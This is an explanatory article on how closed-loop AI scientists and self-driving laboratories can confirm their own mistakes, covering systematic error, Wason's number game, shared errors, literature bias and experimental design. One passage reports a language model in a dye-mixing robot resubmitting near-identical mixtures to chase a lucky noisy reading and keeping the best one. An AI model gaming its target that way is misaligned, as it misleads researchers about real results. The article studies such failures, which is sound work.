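# Error correction and confirmation bias when AI proposes and tests its own scientific hypotheses

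## How a closed research loop works and why it might confirm its own mistakes

In a closed research loop, software proposes a hypothesis, chooses a test, runs it through robots or in code, and uses the result to choose the next hypothesis or experiment, without needing a person to step in between rounds. The idea is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to two robots from King's own research programme. Adam worked on yeast genetics and chose experiments that would separate competing hypotheses, each written in formal logic. Eve screened compounds for drug discovery, with an emphasis on searching a large space efficiently.

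Their descendants are called self-driving laboratories or AI scientists. In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments that software selects and interprets. An AI scientist is a system built on language models that carries out several stages of research, from hypothesis to written result. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* lists Carl, Robin and Kosmos among the current ones. Both kinds of system have a proposer, which suggests a hypothesis, and a tester, which chooses, runs and interprets the test. Sometimes a single model does both jobs, so if it is wrong about something, the test may be wrong in the same way.

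### One turn of the loop

A dye-mixing robot makes a conveniently small example. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, supplied a robot with water and three food colourings and set it to find a mixture that absorbs light the way a target sample does. One turn goes like this:

1. Propose: software fits a model to every mixture measured so far, and the model predicts the absorbance of mixtures that nobody has made yet.
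2. Choose a test: the software picks one recipe, four volumes adding up to 250 microlitres, that it expects to land closer to the target.
3. Run it: the robot pipettes the four liquids into a small well, mixes them and carries the plate to an optical reader.
4. Interpret: the reader measures absorbance at three wavelengths, and the software computes the distance from the target.
5. Update: the new reading joins the record, and the software revises its model.
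6. Repeat.

A round took about four and a half minutes, and a campaign of 48 rounds took about four hours. Qin and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the recipes. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that picks the point its statistical model rates as most promising, matched two of three targets, after 21 and 34 rounds. The language model Claude Opus 5, which wrote its own analysis code, matched all three, after 10, 23 and 11 rounds. Each method had only one campaign per target, so the comparison is weak, but the loop ran unattended with both.

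An AI scientist that works on data follows the same steps with different equipment. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that studies how people choose between two products rated by several experts of unequal reliability. Researchers supply the task, the range of permitted experiments and two starting theories, each written as a program that produces choices. The system then runs on its own. A language-model agent designs a set of product pairs on which the two theories predict different choices, and a measure for scoring the theories. The system recruits participants online, collects their answers and compares them with the choices each theory produces for the same pairs. An agent diagnoses what went wrong, another rewrites or replaces the weaker theory, and the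 next cycle begins. An AI scientist that works on code runs a program as its experiment, and the other steps are much the same.

### Why repetition cures one kind of error only

Every measurement in such a loop is off by a little, and the error has two parts. Random error scatters readings above and below the truth. Systematic error pushes them the same way each time. In symbols:

reading = true value + b + e

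Here b is a constant offset and e is noise that averages to zero, with typical size σ. Averaging n independent readings shrinks the noise to σ/√n, because highs and lows partly cancel, but leaves the offset b unchanged.

Suppose an optical reader has a scatter of 0.020 absorbance units and an offset of 0.010. (The numbers are invented, though 0.010 is the fixed part of the tolerance that the maker states for the dye robot's reader.)

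| Readings averaged | Remaining scatter | Offset | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 25 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The first few repeats help a lot, but the last 75 hardly help at all. They also do some harm, because after 100 readings the average looks precise to 0.002 but is wrong by 0.01. A loop that judges its reliability by how well its repeats agree will grow more confident in the wrong value.

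Something like this happened with the dyes. For the second target, both methods found mixtures with similar absorbance at the three wavelengths the reader measures, but a photograph showed that the two mixtures were different colours. Repeating the absorbance measurements would not have revealed this.

The same experiment shows how a loop can turn random error into systematic error. Once Claude Opus 5 had concluded that only noise separated it from the target, it kept submitting near-identical mixtures to get a lucky reading, and for one target it ran simulations to find the best way to get one. Averaging those readings would have been harmless, but keeping the best one biases the result because it selects the reading in which noise most improved the mixture's apparent match to the target.

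### Wason's number game

One-sided error can come from the choice of tests as well as from instruments. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades under the name confirmation bias, which means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis one already holds.

In the classic experiment, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to find it. They could propose any three numbers, writing down their reason for each choice, and Wason told them whether the numbers fitted. They were to announce the rule only when highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", which is much broader than the rules that 2-4-6 brings to mind.

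Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which later gave the same kind of game to language models, puts the number of students who eventually found the rule at 21.

One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, got a "yes" each time, and announced that each number is two more than the last. Told that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Her next two guesses also described evenly spaced numbers, in different words. She found the answer after 17 minutes, when she tried 1-4-9. Another student, whose first guess was right, had tried 6-4-2 by her fourth triple and got a "no". She then tried less regular spacing until the order of the numbers was the only condition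 left.

Wason measured the difference by dividing the number of triples that broke each student's written idea by the number that fitted it. The ratio averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right at once and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong, so the second group tested about four triples that fitted their idea for every one that broke it. They also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 triples compared with 8 for the first group. Among students who made a second announcement, the ratio was 0.50 for those who now got it right and 0.19 for those who were wrong again.

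### When a friendly test can still refute

It is tempting to conclude that testers should always look for cases where their hypothesis predicts "no". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that this is too quick. They defined a positive test as a test of a case in which the current hypothesis predicts "yes", and pointed out that whether such a test can refute anything depends on how the hypothesis and the truth overlap. Take the hypothesis "increasing by 2" and vary the true rule:

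| True rule | Positive test (increases by 2) | Negative test (does not) |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers: hypothesis too narrow | 6-8-10 gets "yes", as every such triple will | 2-4-7 gets "yes" and refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers: hypothesis too broad | 1-3-5 gets "no" and refutes it | 2-4-7 gets "no", as every such triple will |
| Three even numbers: partial overlap | 1-3-5 gets "no" and refutes it | 4-6-2 gets "yes" and refutes it |

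A positive test can refute a hypothesis that is broader than the truth, but never one that is narrower. Wason designed his game so that nearly every natural guess was too narrow, which makes positive testing look worse than it usually is.

Klayman and Ha also argued that positive tests are often more likely to find a mistake than negative ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stars have planets, and a hypothesis picks out 100 stars, 60 of them correctly. It wrongly includes 40 stars and misses another 40. Checking a star the hypothesis picked, which is a positive test, has a 40% chance of finding a mistake, compared with about 4% for checking one of the other 900. Positive tests have this advantage whenever the property is rare and the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as actually have it. They lose it in Wason's game because "increasing by 2" covers only a tiny fraction of the sequences that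 "increasing" covers.

This matters for research loops because an optimiser mostly runs positive tests, measuring where its model predicts success. If the model overrates a region, the next few measurements will show the error. But if it wrongly predicts that a region is poor, the loop may never test it. On the dye target that Bayesian optimisation missed, the readings from its later mixtures were sound, but the mixtures were almost uniformly red, and its best error stayed about five times as large as in its first campaign. Qin and colleagues read this as a search that had settled into a narrow region.

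### Four statistical terms

Wason always gave his participants correct answers, but laboratory results are noisy. Klayman and Ha note that, with noisy results, a contrary result is evidence against a hypothesis but does not conclusively disprove it. Researchers handle this with a few standard tools.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. A false positive is a test result that indicates an effect where none exists. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Held-out data are data not used to build or choose a model, so they test it more fairly than the data it was fitted to.

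Wason's figures illustrate the first three. The difference between 1.79 and 0.24 had a p-value of 0.0002, so chance is a poor explanation. The difference between 0.50 and 0.19 had a p-value of 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. That comparison had only ten students in one group and nine in the other. A sample that small has little power, so the result doesn't settle whether the difference is real.

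None of these tools protects against a constant offset. In the invented example above, the average of 100 readings was five standard errors from the truth. A test of whether the sample differed from its true value would give a p-value below one in a million, even though the difference came entirely from the instrument. Held-out readings from the same instrument would have the same offset.

### Two answers

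Some researchers argue that a closed loop can find such errors by itself, and faster than people can, because experiments provide an outside check. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on this principle: "If it disagrees with experiment, it is wrong." However, the paper doubts that present agents meet this standard. King adds that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world, unlike a rival in business or war, has no strategy for deceiving the investigator. A loop can test its ideas against the physical world every few minutes without tiring. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also propose dividing the work among four agents, with one to generate ideas, another to criticise them, a third to test predictions against data and a fourth to coordinate, though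 they concede that current AI systems used in isolation do not reliably falsify hypotheses.

In tests of AutoCog, data could overrule the language model's expectations, if slowly. Jagadish and colleagues worried that the system might only rediscover theories its language model had read about, so they fed it simulated choices from six odd strategies, such as alternating between the options. Within five cycles it found theories that reproduced four of them, usually with the exact mechanism. The other two took up to twenty cycles, and the system only approximated them. With human participants, it also produced a new claim, that an expert's rating sways people less and less as it climbs. The researchers then preregistered the prediction, recording it and their planned analysis before seeing any data, and it held up with new participants. This last check is the most convincing evidence, and the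 researchers added it after the loop had finished.

Others argue that experiments are not really an independent check, because the loop decides which ones to run and what the results mean, and each experiment provides evidence only on the question it was designed to address. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) calls this danger a self-confirmation loop, in which the same system proposes an idea, chooses the test, interprets the outcome and evaluates its own conclusion. King, despite trusting experiments as a check, warns that every step in the process can fail and that AI scientists could "automate error", and wants results reproduced in other laboratories, not just repeated on the same platform.

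*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) found that language models could respond to evidence against their hypotheses but were bad at finding it. Two models had to identify an unknown equation by choosing their own measurements. The equation had a narrow peak in a part of the range that the starting data missed. Random measurements would have hit the peak region in 82% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 hit it in 19 of 32 and GPT-6.1-Sol in 1 of 32. In a larger set of Sonnet runs, all ten that measured the peak region at three or more positions ended with the right equation.

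Wason's students had the same trouble. They received accurate, immediate and free feedback, yet most of them still announced a wrong rule. Many recovered because they were told that their conclusion was wrong, but as Wason remarked, real life has no authority to do that. In some fields a machine comes close to filling that role. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing in mathematics, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

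External validation is still rare. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, reviewed 24 runnable systems, mostly for machine-learning research, and classed nine as closed loops. Seven of the nine mechanically re-ran experiments, one had only self-reported validation, and the only one with external validation predated language-model agents. The sample is small and leans towards fields that seldom involve physical experiments, so it is better evidence that checks are missing than that results are wrong.

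The first camp seems right that experiments can correct a loop, and the second seems right that they often won't. How often they do depends on how independent the test is of the idea it tests. *Discovery Foundation Models* points out that two reviewers can share a base model, two simulations can share assumptions about mechanism, and a replication can reuse the original protocol and analysis.

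## Listing what the proposer and the tester have in common

Anyone who has to judge a closed loop can start before seeing any results, by listing everything that the proposer and the tester both depend on. A shared error is a mistake in both that lets a false hypothesis pass its test, and it has to get in through something on that list. Seven components are worth checking in almost any loop:

| Shared component | A false result it could let through |
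|---|---|
| Model weights | A plausible but wrong mechanism, which the model first suggests and then reads into ambiguous data |
| Training literature | An effect that early papers reported and later studies failed to find |
| Reference database | A "discovery" that repeats a wrong entry or restates a link already in the database |
| Simulator | A drug molecule that binds well only because the simulation leaves out some of the chemistry |
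| Instrument | A match that holds only for the quantities the instrument measures |
| Analysis code | An effect that comes from mixed-up units, or from a file conversion that altered the molecule |
| Objective | A candidate with an excellent score and no practical use |

The dye robot's trouble with its second target belongs in the instrument row, because the robot used the same optical reader to guide its search and to check the match.

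Analysis code is easy to overlook because much of it just converts data from one form to another. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents in chemistry, describes agents that turn a molecule's text code into a structure file, convert that file into input for a program that predicts binding, and reduce a simulation to a few stability scores. If a conversion loses part of the structure, every later program can work correctly but on the wrong molecule. The review recommends testing whether the molecule stays the same throughout the process, as well as whether the final answer is right.

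### When a replacement has the same fault

Replacing a component that the proposer and tester share may not remove a shared error, because different products can have the same fault. *Нейросети уличили в незнании химии при создании лекарств* (Nikolaev, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology checked four popular AI programs that predict how a drug molecule binds to a protein. They concluded that the programs ignore the molecule's electric charge, which can change with its surroundings and affects whether the drug works. If a loop proposed molecules with one of these programs and tested them with another, both could wrongly predict that the same molecule would bind.

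Many AI scientists include a critic, an agent instructed to find fault with the others' ideas. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a critic can only re-rank ideas the base model has already produced. Using another company's model as the critic may not help much either. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, the answers converged on similar ideas. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although the convergence doesn't prove a shared error, since models may agree on an idea because it is good. The paper also cites an experiment in which one model picked up another's systematic tendency by training only on number sequences the other had generated, so it also matters whether one model was trained on the other's output.

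Tests against a database can be misleading when the test data resemble the training data too closely. Mahale (2026), in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, summarises a study by Brière and colleagues of models that predict missing links in a network of drugs, genes and diseases. Researchers usually test such models by hiding some known links at random and checking whether the models recover them. Brière and colleagues found that leakage, meaning overlap between training and test information, inflated the scores in this test, especially for finding new uses for existing drugs. The models performed substantially worse on drugs or diseases with no links in the training data, and on an independent set of rare diseases. They had still learned something beyond simple features such as how many links each item has.

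The objective is the hardest item to replace, because people usually choose it before the loop starts. Bisht and colleagues use the example of solid electrolytes, materials that could carry lithium ions in a battery without liquid. A system told to maximise conductivity follows a human decision to put conductivity ahead of stability, ease of manufacture and recycling. Even if all its measurements are accurate, the material it selects could be useless in a battery.

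### What a shared error does to the arithmetic

Suppose a loop makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are true. Its test passes 80% of true proposals and 5% of false ones. The chance that a passing proposal is true is the number of true proposals that pass divided by the total number that pass.

Now suppose that the proposer and tester share an error that makes 20% of the false proposals (180 of the 900) always pass. The other 720 still pass 5% of the time. Every row of the table after the top two includes this shared error.

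| What the proposal has passed | True proposals left | False proposals left | Chance it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no shared error | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 900 × 0.05 = 45 | 80/125 = 64% |
| Two independent tests, no shared error | 100 × 0.8² = 64 | 900 × 0.05² = 2.25 | 64/66.25 = 97% |
| One test, shared error | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 180 + 720 × 0.05 = 216 | 80/296 = 27% |
| The same test twice, shared error | 100 × 0.8² = 64 | 180 + 720 × 0.05² = 181.8 | 64/245.8 = 26% |
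| One test with the shared error, then one without it | 80 × 0.8 = 64 | 216 × 0.05 = 10.8 | 64/74.8 = 86% |

Repeating a test does not remove an error it shares with the proposer. Without a shared error, a second pass raises the probability that a proposal is true from 64% to 97%. With one, a second pass slightly lowers that probability, because a fifth of the true proposals fail the repeat, while the 180 false proposals that the shared error lets through all pass again. Requiring ten passes in a row would keep about 11 true proposals and all 180 false ones, so a proposal that survived would have a 6% chance of being true. A test without the shared error helps, although it is no more accurate in other respects, because it rejects 95% of the 180, just as it does with other false proposals.

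A shared error would make the loop's results appear more reproducible. About 83% of the proposals that pass once would pass again, compared with 53% if there were no shared error. But only 25% of the proposals that passed once in the faulty loop would pass a test without the shared error. A team that can run only a few outside tests could therefore learn a lot by running them on a random sample of the loop's successes and comparing the pass rate with that of the loop's own repeat tests.

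All these numbers are invented, and in a real loop nobody would know the 20% in advance. Even if just over 4% of false proposals always passed, the chance that a proposal is true after one pass would fall from 64% to 50%. If the second test is partly independent, with the same blind spot for half of the 180 false proposals, the chance after both tests is only 40%, compared with 26% for a plain repeat and 86% for a test without the shared error.

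A proposer with bad ideas is a different problem from an error that the proposer and tester share, because good, independent tests can make up for a lot of bad proposals. If only 5% of proposals were true instead of 10%, and the tests were independent, 46% of the proposals that passed one test would be true, as would 93% of those that passed two.

### The published literature as a shared source

Scientific papers enter the loop through the language model's training data and through searches the system makes while it runs. If journals prefer positive results, both routes favour hypotheses that look better supported than they are. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that AI scientists could greatly accelerate this old problem.

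Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it. Early studies supported the idea, but a large replication across many laboratories in 2016 found little evidence for it. An AI scientist asked to propose ways of improving people's self-control might find the early studies but miss the replication. It could then write a well-referenced proposal, and an automated evaluator could reward the proposal for its references, without either system inventing a fact. This is a thought experiment, and a current model would probably know about a failure as famous as ego depletion. Obscure claims whose failures nobody published are more likely to mislead it.

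The damage from a biased literature depends on how the proposals are tested. When a robot runs a real experiment, the bias mostly wastes time on poor proposals. When the "test" is a literature search or a language model's judgement of plausibility, the same bias can also let them pass. Chauhan calls one version of this replication laundering, in which one AI system publishes a claim, another cites it as evidence, and the claim then appears confirmed although nobody has run a new experiment.

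To measure how far the literature overstates success, Chauhan defines a null result gap:

Δ = P(the literature presents a hypothesis as positive, given that it is published) − P(the hypothesis is true or replicates, given that it is published)

A gap of zero would mean that published claims hold up as often as they appear to. Chauhan gives three estimates:

| Field | Estimated gap | Main evidence |
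|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | 0.60 | Researchers reproduced 11 of 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies |
| Psychology | 0.56 | An assumed 92% of hypotheses presented as successful, minus the 36% of 100 studies that replicated |
| Cancer biology | 0.35 | A large replication project with mixed results |

The psychology figure is the only one whose subtraction is shown, and it counts every failed replication as a false hypothesis, although replications also miss real effects. If replications detected 80% of true effects and wrongly confirmed 5% of false ones, a 36% success rate would imply that about 41% of the hypotheses were true, and the gap would shrink slightly to 0.51. If they detected only half of the true effects, about 69% of the hypotheses would be true and the gap would be 0.23. So the estimate could be off by more than a factor of two with the same replication results.

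The drug-discovery figure of 0.60 is less well supported. Eleven out of 53 is 0.21, and subtracting that from 0.92 would give 0.71. Chauhan calls 0.60 a rough estimate and doesn't show how it was calculated. The 53 studies were also about cancer, so the contrast with 0.35 for "cancer biology" can hardly come from a difference between two fields. It more likely comes from which studies each team picked and what it counted as success.

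Both terms in the definition cover only published hypotheses, so unpublished failures don't affect the gap. A field could leave thousands of failed experiments unpublished and still have a gap of zero if everything it published was true. The gap is useful for measuring how much published claims are overstated, but it doesn't measure how much is missing from the record.

Chauhan then estimates how much an AI scientist would magnify the problem by multiplying factors of 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for writing them up and 1.2 for automated evaluation, which gives about 2.18. Chauhan assumes these factors, with loose support from related research. The support for the evaluation factor, for instance, includes the finding that language-model judges tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, which is not a preference for positive results. Chauhan argues that the conclusion holds with smaller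 factors, since even 1.1 at each stage gives 1.33. But the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so it rules out the possibility that a stage corrects the bias. In one passage Chauhan also multiplies the psychology gap by the factors and gets 1.22, although a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

Chauhan describes the gaps as order-of-magnitude estimates, drawn from fields with unusually good replication records, and says nobody has yet calibrated the factors on a working AI scientist. That description seems right. The evidence that published results look too positive is strong, at least in these fields, but the claim that AI scientists double the distortion is a guess.

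Tests show more directly that language models can miss warnings about bad papers. Chauhan cites a 2025 test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised similar concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. In another test, three chatbots drew on 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. Newer models may do better, but an assessor can check this with little effort by planting a few retracted papers in the loop's library.

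### What nobody wrote down

Bisht and colleagues argue that the literature omits two kinds of knowledge that laboratories depend on, and that this is a more fundamental problem than exaggeration.

The proposer and the tester both lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers seldom put in papers. People who work on solid electrolytes learn which recipes reliably produce unwanted by-products despite what the published method says, and which conductivity readings reflect the sample's shape rather than the material. A system trained on papers learns neither. It may propose a material because of a misleading reading in an old paper, then test it by measuring it the same way, with no reason to distrust the result.

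The other is knowledge of failure. Journals rarely publish negative results, and even papers that report successes leave out the failed attempts. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on records that included unpublished failed syntheses. The model predicted the conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds better than experienced chemists did. Bisht and colleagues also cite simulated discovery tasks in which language models could extend known results but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis.

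The vanadium study shows that failed experiments contain useful information. A closed loop without the old records isn't necessarily stuck, because it produces its own failures and can store every one, which is an advantage over a human laboratory whose failures sit in abandoned notebooks. Its own records help only in the region it has explored, and only if it labels its failures correctly. If a faulty oven ruins a good recipe, the loop will record the recipe as bad.

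For published sources, Chauhan proposes that developers publish a "training corpus card" that states which sources the system uses, what share of the indexed claims are negative or failed results, how the system handles retractions, and whether its own reports can re-enter its library. In a made-up example, 8% of the indexed claims are negative results, and generated reports stay out of the library until a person has audited them. The card would fill in one row of the inventory without guesswork, though it wouldn't supply the missing failures.

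### How an early mistake joins the list

The list of what the proposer and the tester have in common also grows as the loop runs. Once the system accepts a result, the proposer bases new hypotheses on it and the tester treats it as true, so a mistake made in the first hour can affect both for the rest of the campaign.

*Mozi* (2026), which describes a drug-discovery agent, gives an example from the first stage, choosing a protein to target. Many proteins come in several variants, and an agent might pick one that has nothing to do with the disease. Later stages search for molecules that bind to the protein and then improve them. Even if these stages worked accurately, they would use hours of computing to produce worthless results.

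Long chains of reasoning are fragile. If a conclusion depends on three earlier results, each 64% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 26%. If each is 97% likely to be true, the chance is about 90%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this multiplication is only a baseline, because an agent may recover from a mistake and one mistake may make the next more likely. In its illustrative model, a run's long-term survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers from it.

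Mukherjee (2026) brought the problem to the drug industry's attention in a BioPharma Dive article, *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*. A chemistry agent had to find out whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile system. It made a small error and carried on. The case most likely comes from *ChemToolAgent* (2024), a study of how tools affect language-model agents in chemistry, which includes a step-by-step record of an agent answering such a question.

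In that record, the agent first called a program that predicts side effects. The program returned an error message that the text code for the molecule was invalid. The agent decided to rewrite the code in a standard form and try again. Its final answer was "yes", but the correct answer was "no".

The agent may have made a mistake before the invalid code. The question was about *known* side effects, which calls for looking something up, but the agent chose a program that estimates how likely each side effect is. Even with a correct code for the molecule, a high probability would not have shown that anyone had observed the effect. A check that looked only for error messages would have missed this. One wrong answer from a 2024 system is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen, and the only harm here was the wrong answer itself. In a loop, that "yes" could have removed a good compound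 from every later round.

Larger studies of agents outside the laboratory suggest that the pattern is common. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined what happened after an agent's first mistake. In 69.5% of the runs the agent never recovered, and in 38.5% it never flagged the error in its reasoning. If those percentages cover the same runs, then in at least three runs out of ten the agent flagged the error and still didn't recover. Faulty reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. So the errors that are easiest to see, such as a bad command, often result from an earlier bad decision. Language models did much of the judging, so the agents and their judges also had a component in common, though the two judges that the study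 compared agreed fairly well.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied agents that operate ordinary computer programs and found a median of 17 steps between the root cause of a failure and the point where the failure became evident. The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots, so in some cases they could no longer see the cause by then. A laboratory agent with limited memory could have the same problem if days of experiments separated a mistake from its visible effects.

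Repeating the latest step is a poor way to fix a mistake inherited from an earlier one. In a case study in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a conventional agent had to predict the product of a chemical reaction and then calculate the product's properties. It got the product wrong, and when the property calculations behaved inconsistently, it retried similar calculations and never went back to the product. This is an example of the "same test twice" row of the table, though the case comes from the developers of a rival kind of agent and may show the conventional one at its worst.

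*Mozi* recommends dividing the work into stages and checking each stage's output before the next begins. A useful check for the wrong protein variant would go back to evidence about the disease. Testing how well the molecules bind would not reveal the mistake, because they might bind well to the wrong variant. Recording which later results depend on each accepted result would also help the team know what to retest if that result turns out to be wrong.

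## Choosing experiments that can expose a wrong model

An AI system that tests its own hypotheses can discover a mistake in its model only by running an experiment for which the mistake leads to a wrong prediction. But the system usually uses that same model to choose its experiments.

### How a planning algorithm chooses

One widely used method starts from a model with uncertain parameters, such as a slope or a reaction rate. The software assigns a probability to every possible value of the parameters and revises those probabilities after each result. To score a candidate experiment x, it does three things:

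1. It uses the model to list the results y that x could produce, with a probability for each.
2. For each result, it calculates how much that result would narrow down the parameters.
3. It averages the narrowing over all the results, giving likelier results more weight.

Researchers call this average the expected information gain (EIG), and the software runs whichever experiment has the highest one. With θ for the parameters:

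EIG(x) = E[ H(θ) − H(θ | x, y) ]

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and E is the average over the results that the model predicts. An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − E[ H(y | x, θ) ]

Expected information gain is the total uncertainty about an experiment's result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known, which is just noise. It is high when different parameter values give clear but different predictions. Uncertainty that comes only from noisy measurement does not increase it.

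Suppose a loop is considering two explanations, A and B, and thinks them equally likely. It can run one of three experiments, each with a yes-or-no result (the numbers are invented):

| Experiment | Chance of "yes" under A | Chance of "yes" under B | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 99% | 99% | 0 |

Experiment 1 scores highest by a wide margin. But if A and B are both wrong, and experiment 3 would produce a "no" every time, then experiment 3 would be the most valuable of the three. It still scores zero, because the calculation only includes results that A or B predicts.

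A model is misspecified when none of the explanations it allows is the true one. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, point out that a modeller who uses a model to design experiments also relies on it to interpret them. They illustrate the danger of misspecification with a simulated search for two hidden signal sources. With a correct model, the tests clustered around the sources. When faults corrupted some of the readings and the model did not allow for that, the algorithm explored badly and failed to locate the sources.

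### Bayesian optimisation has a different goal

Bayesian optimisation, which the dye robot used, scores an experiment by how good its result is likely to be. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BayesEvolve*, use a typical rule in a system where a language model helps to propose candidates. For a quantity that should be as low as possible, the rule is:

score(x) = −μ(x) + β σ(x)

The model predicts the value μ(x) with uncertainty σ(x), and β sets how much weight uncertainty gets in the search. A confident prediction of a poor result therefore gets a low score and may go untested. This is sensible when the aim is to find a good recipe, because the model doesn't need to be accurate about bad ones, but it limits the conclusions that the results can support. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that an optimisation run in a self-driving laboratory supports the claim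 that the system reached its target under the stated conditions, but not a claim about a general mechanism.

The exploration term also depends on σ being roughly accurate. Wu and colleagues checked 60,800 predictions for candidates outside the model's training data. If the uncertainties were accurate, about 68% of the true values would fall within one σ of the prediction and 95% within two, but only 43% and 65% did. The model still ranked candidates fairly well, which made it useful for searching. However, overconfidence shrinks the bonus for exploring somewhere new. The test used five artificial functions, not laboratory data, but any team can run the same check on its own loop.

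### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small example shows how informative-looking experiments can leave a large error in place. Let the truth be y = x² for x between −1 and 1, and let the loop assume a straight line, y = a + bx, with a little noise. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, give a formula for linear models that amounts to:

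EIG(x) = ½ log(1 + v(x)/σ²)

Now σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and v(x) is the variance in the prediction at x that comes from not knowing a and b exactly. The most informative experiment is therefore wherever v(x) is largest. For a straight line:

v(x) = Var(a) + 2x Cov(a, b) + x² Var(b)

This is a parabola that opens upwards, so its highest point on the interval is always at one of the ends. The loop tests one end, then the other, and never tests any point between them. If the true relationship were a straight line, this would be the right choice, because widely separated points give the most precise estimate of the slope.

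Both ends give y = 1, apart from noise. The loop fits the flat line y = 1, which matches all its data. After n tests at each end, with little prior knowledge of a and b, v(x) is σ²(1 + x²)/(2n). Since v(x) is smallest at x = 0, the loop's estimated uncertainty is lowest where its error is largest.

The mean squared error over the whole interval is:

- for the loop's line, y = 1: the average of (1 − x²)², which is 1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15, or 0.53
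- for the best straight line, y = 1/3: the average of (x² − 1/3)², which is 1/5 − 2/9 + 1/9 = 4/45, or 0.09

The loop's error is six times as large as it needed to be. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) offers a way to split such errors into parts. Here 4/45 comes from using a straight line at all, and the other 20/45 comes from where the loop tested. The second part is active learning bias, the lasting prediction error that results from fitting a model to data the model itself selected. Active learning means letting an algorithm choose its own next data points. More tests at the ends would reduce neither part of the error.

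One test at x = 0 exposes the failure, because the line predicts 1 and the reading is about 0. But the loop has to compare the reading with the prediction before it refits. If it just adds the new reading to 50 old ones at each end, the line drops from 1 to 0.99 and the error from 0.53 to 0.52, so the updated fit shows no obvious sign of a problem.

### How the bias behaves in simulations

Sloman and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison at a larger scale. The true relation was a quadratic curve with randomly drawn coefficients, and the learner assumed a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, the learner took 100 measurements, choosing them either by expected information gain or at random. With a quadratic or cubic model, choosing by information gain led to good predictions sooner, but random choice eventually did equally well. With the straight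 line, choosing by information gain led to worse predictions than random choice.

They also measured how far the best available line was from each true curve. The worse the mismatch, the larger the bias, and the same pattern appeared when they fitted quadratics to cubic curves. For a linear model, the formula chooses each experiment using only the places already tested, never the measured values of y. The sequence of experiments in these simulations was therefore fixed from the start, even though the learner refitted its line after every reading. A larger mismatch made the same lopsided data more harmful, but it didn't lead the learner to choose worse experiments.

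When the learner assumed ten times as much noise as there really was, the bias nearly disappeared, and planned and random measurements gave almost identical results. The bias was still almost gone when Sloman and colleagues gave the model that assumed more noise the experiments chosen by the original model. So the benefit came almost entirely from wider predictions, not better experiments.

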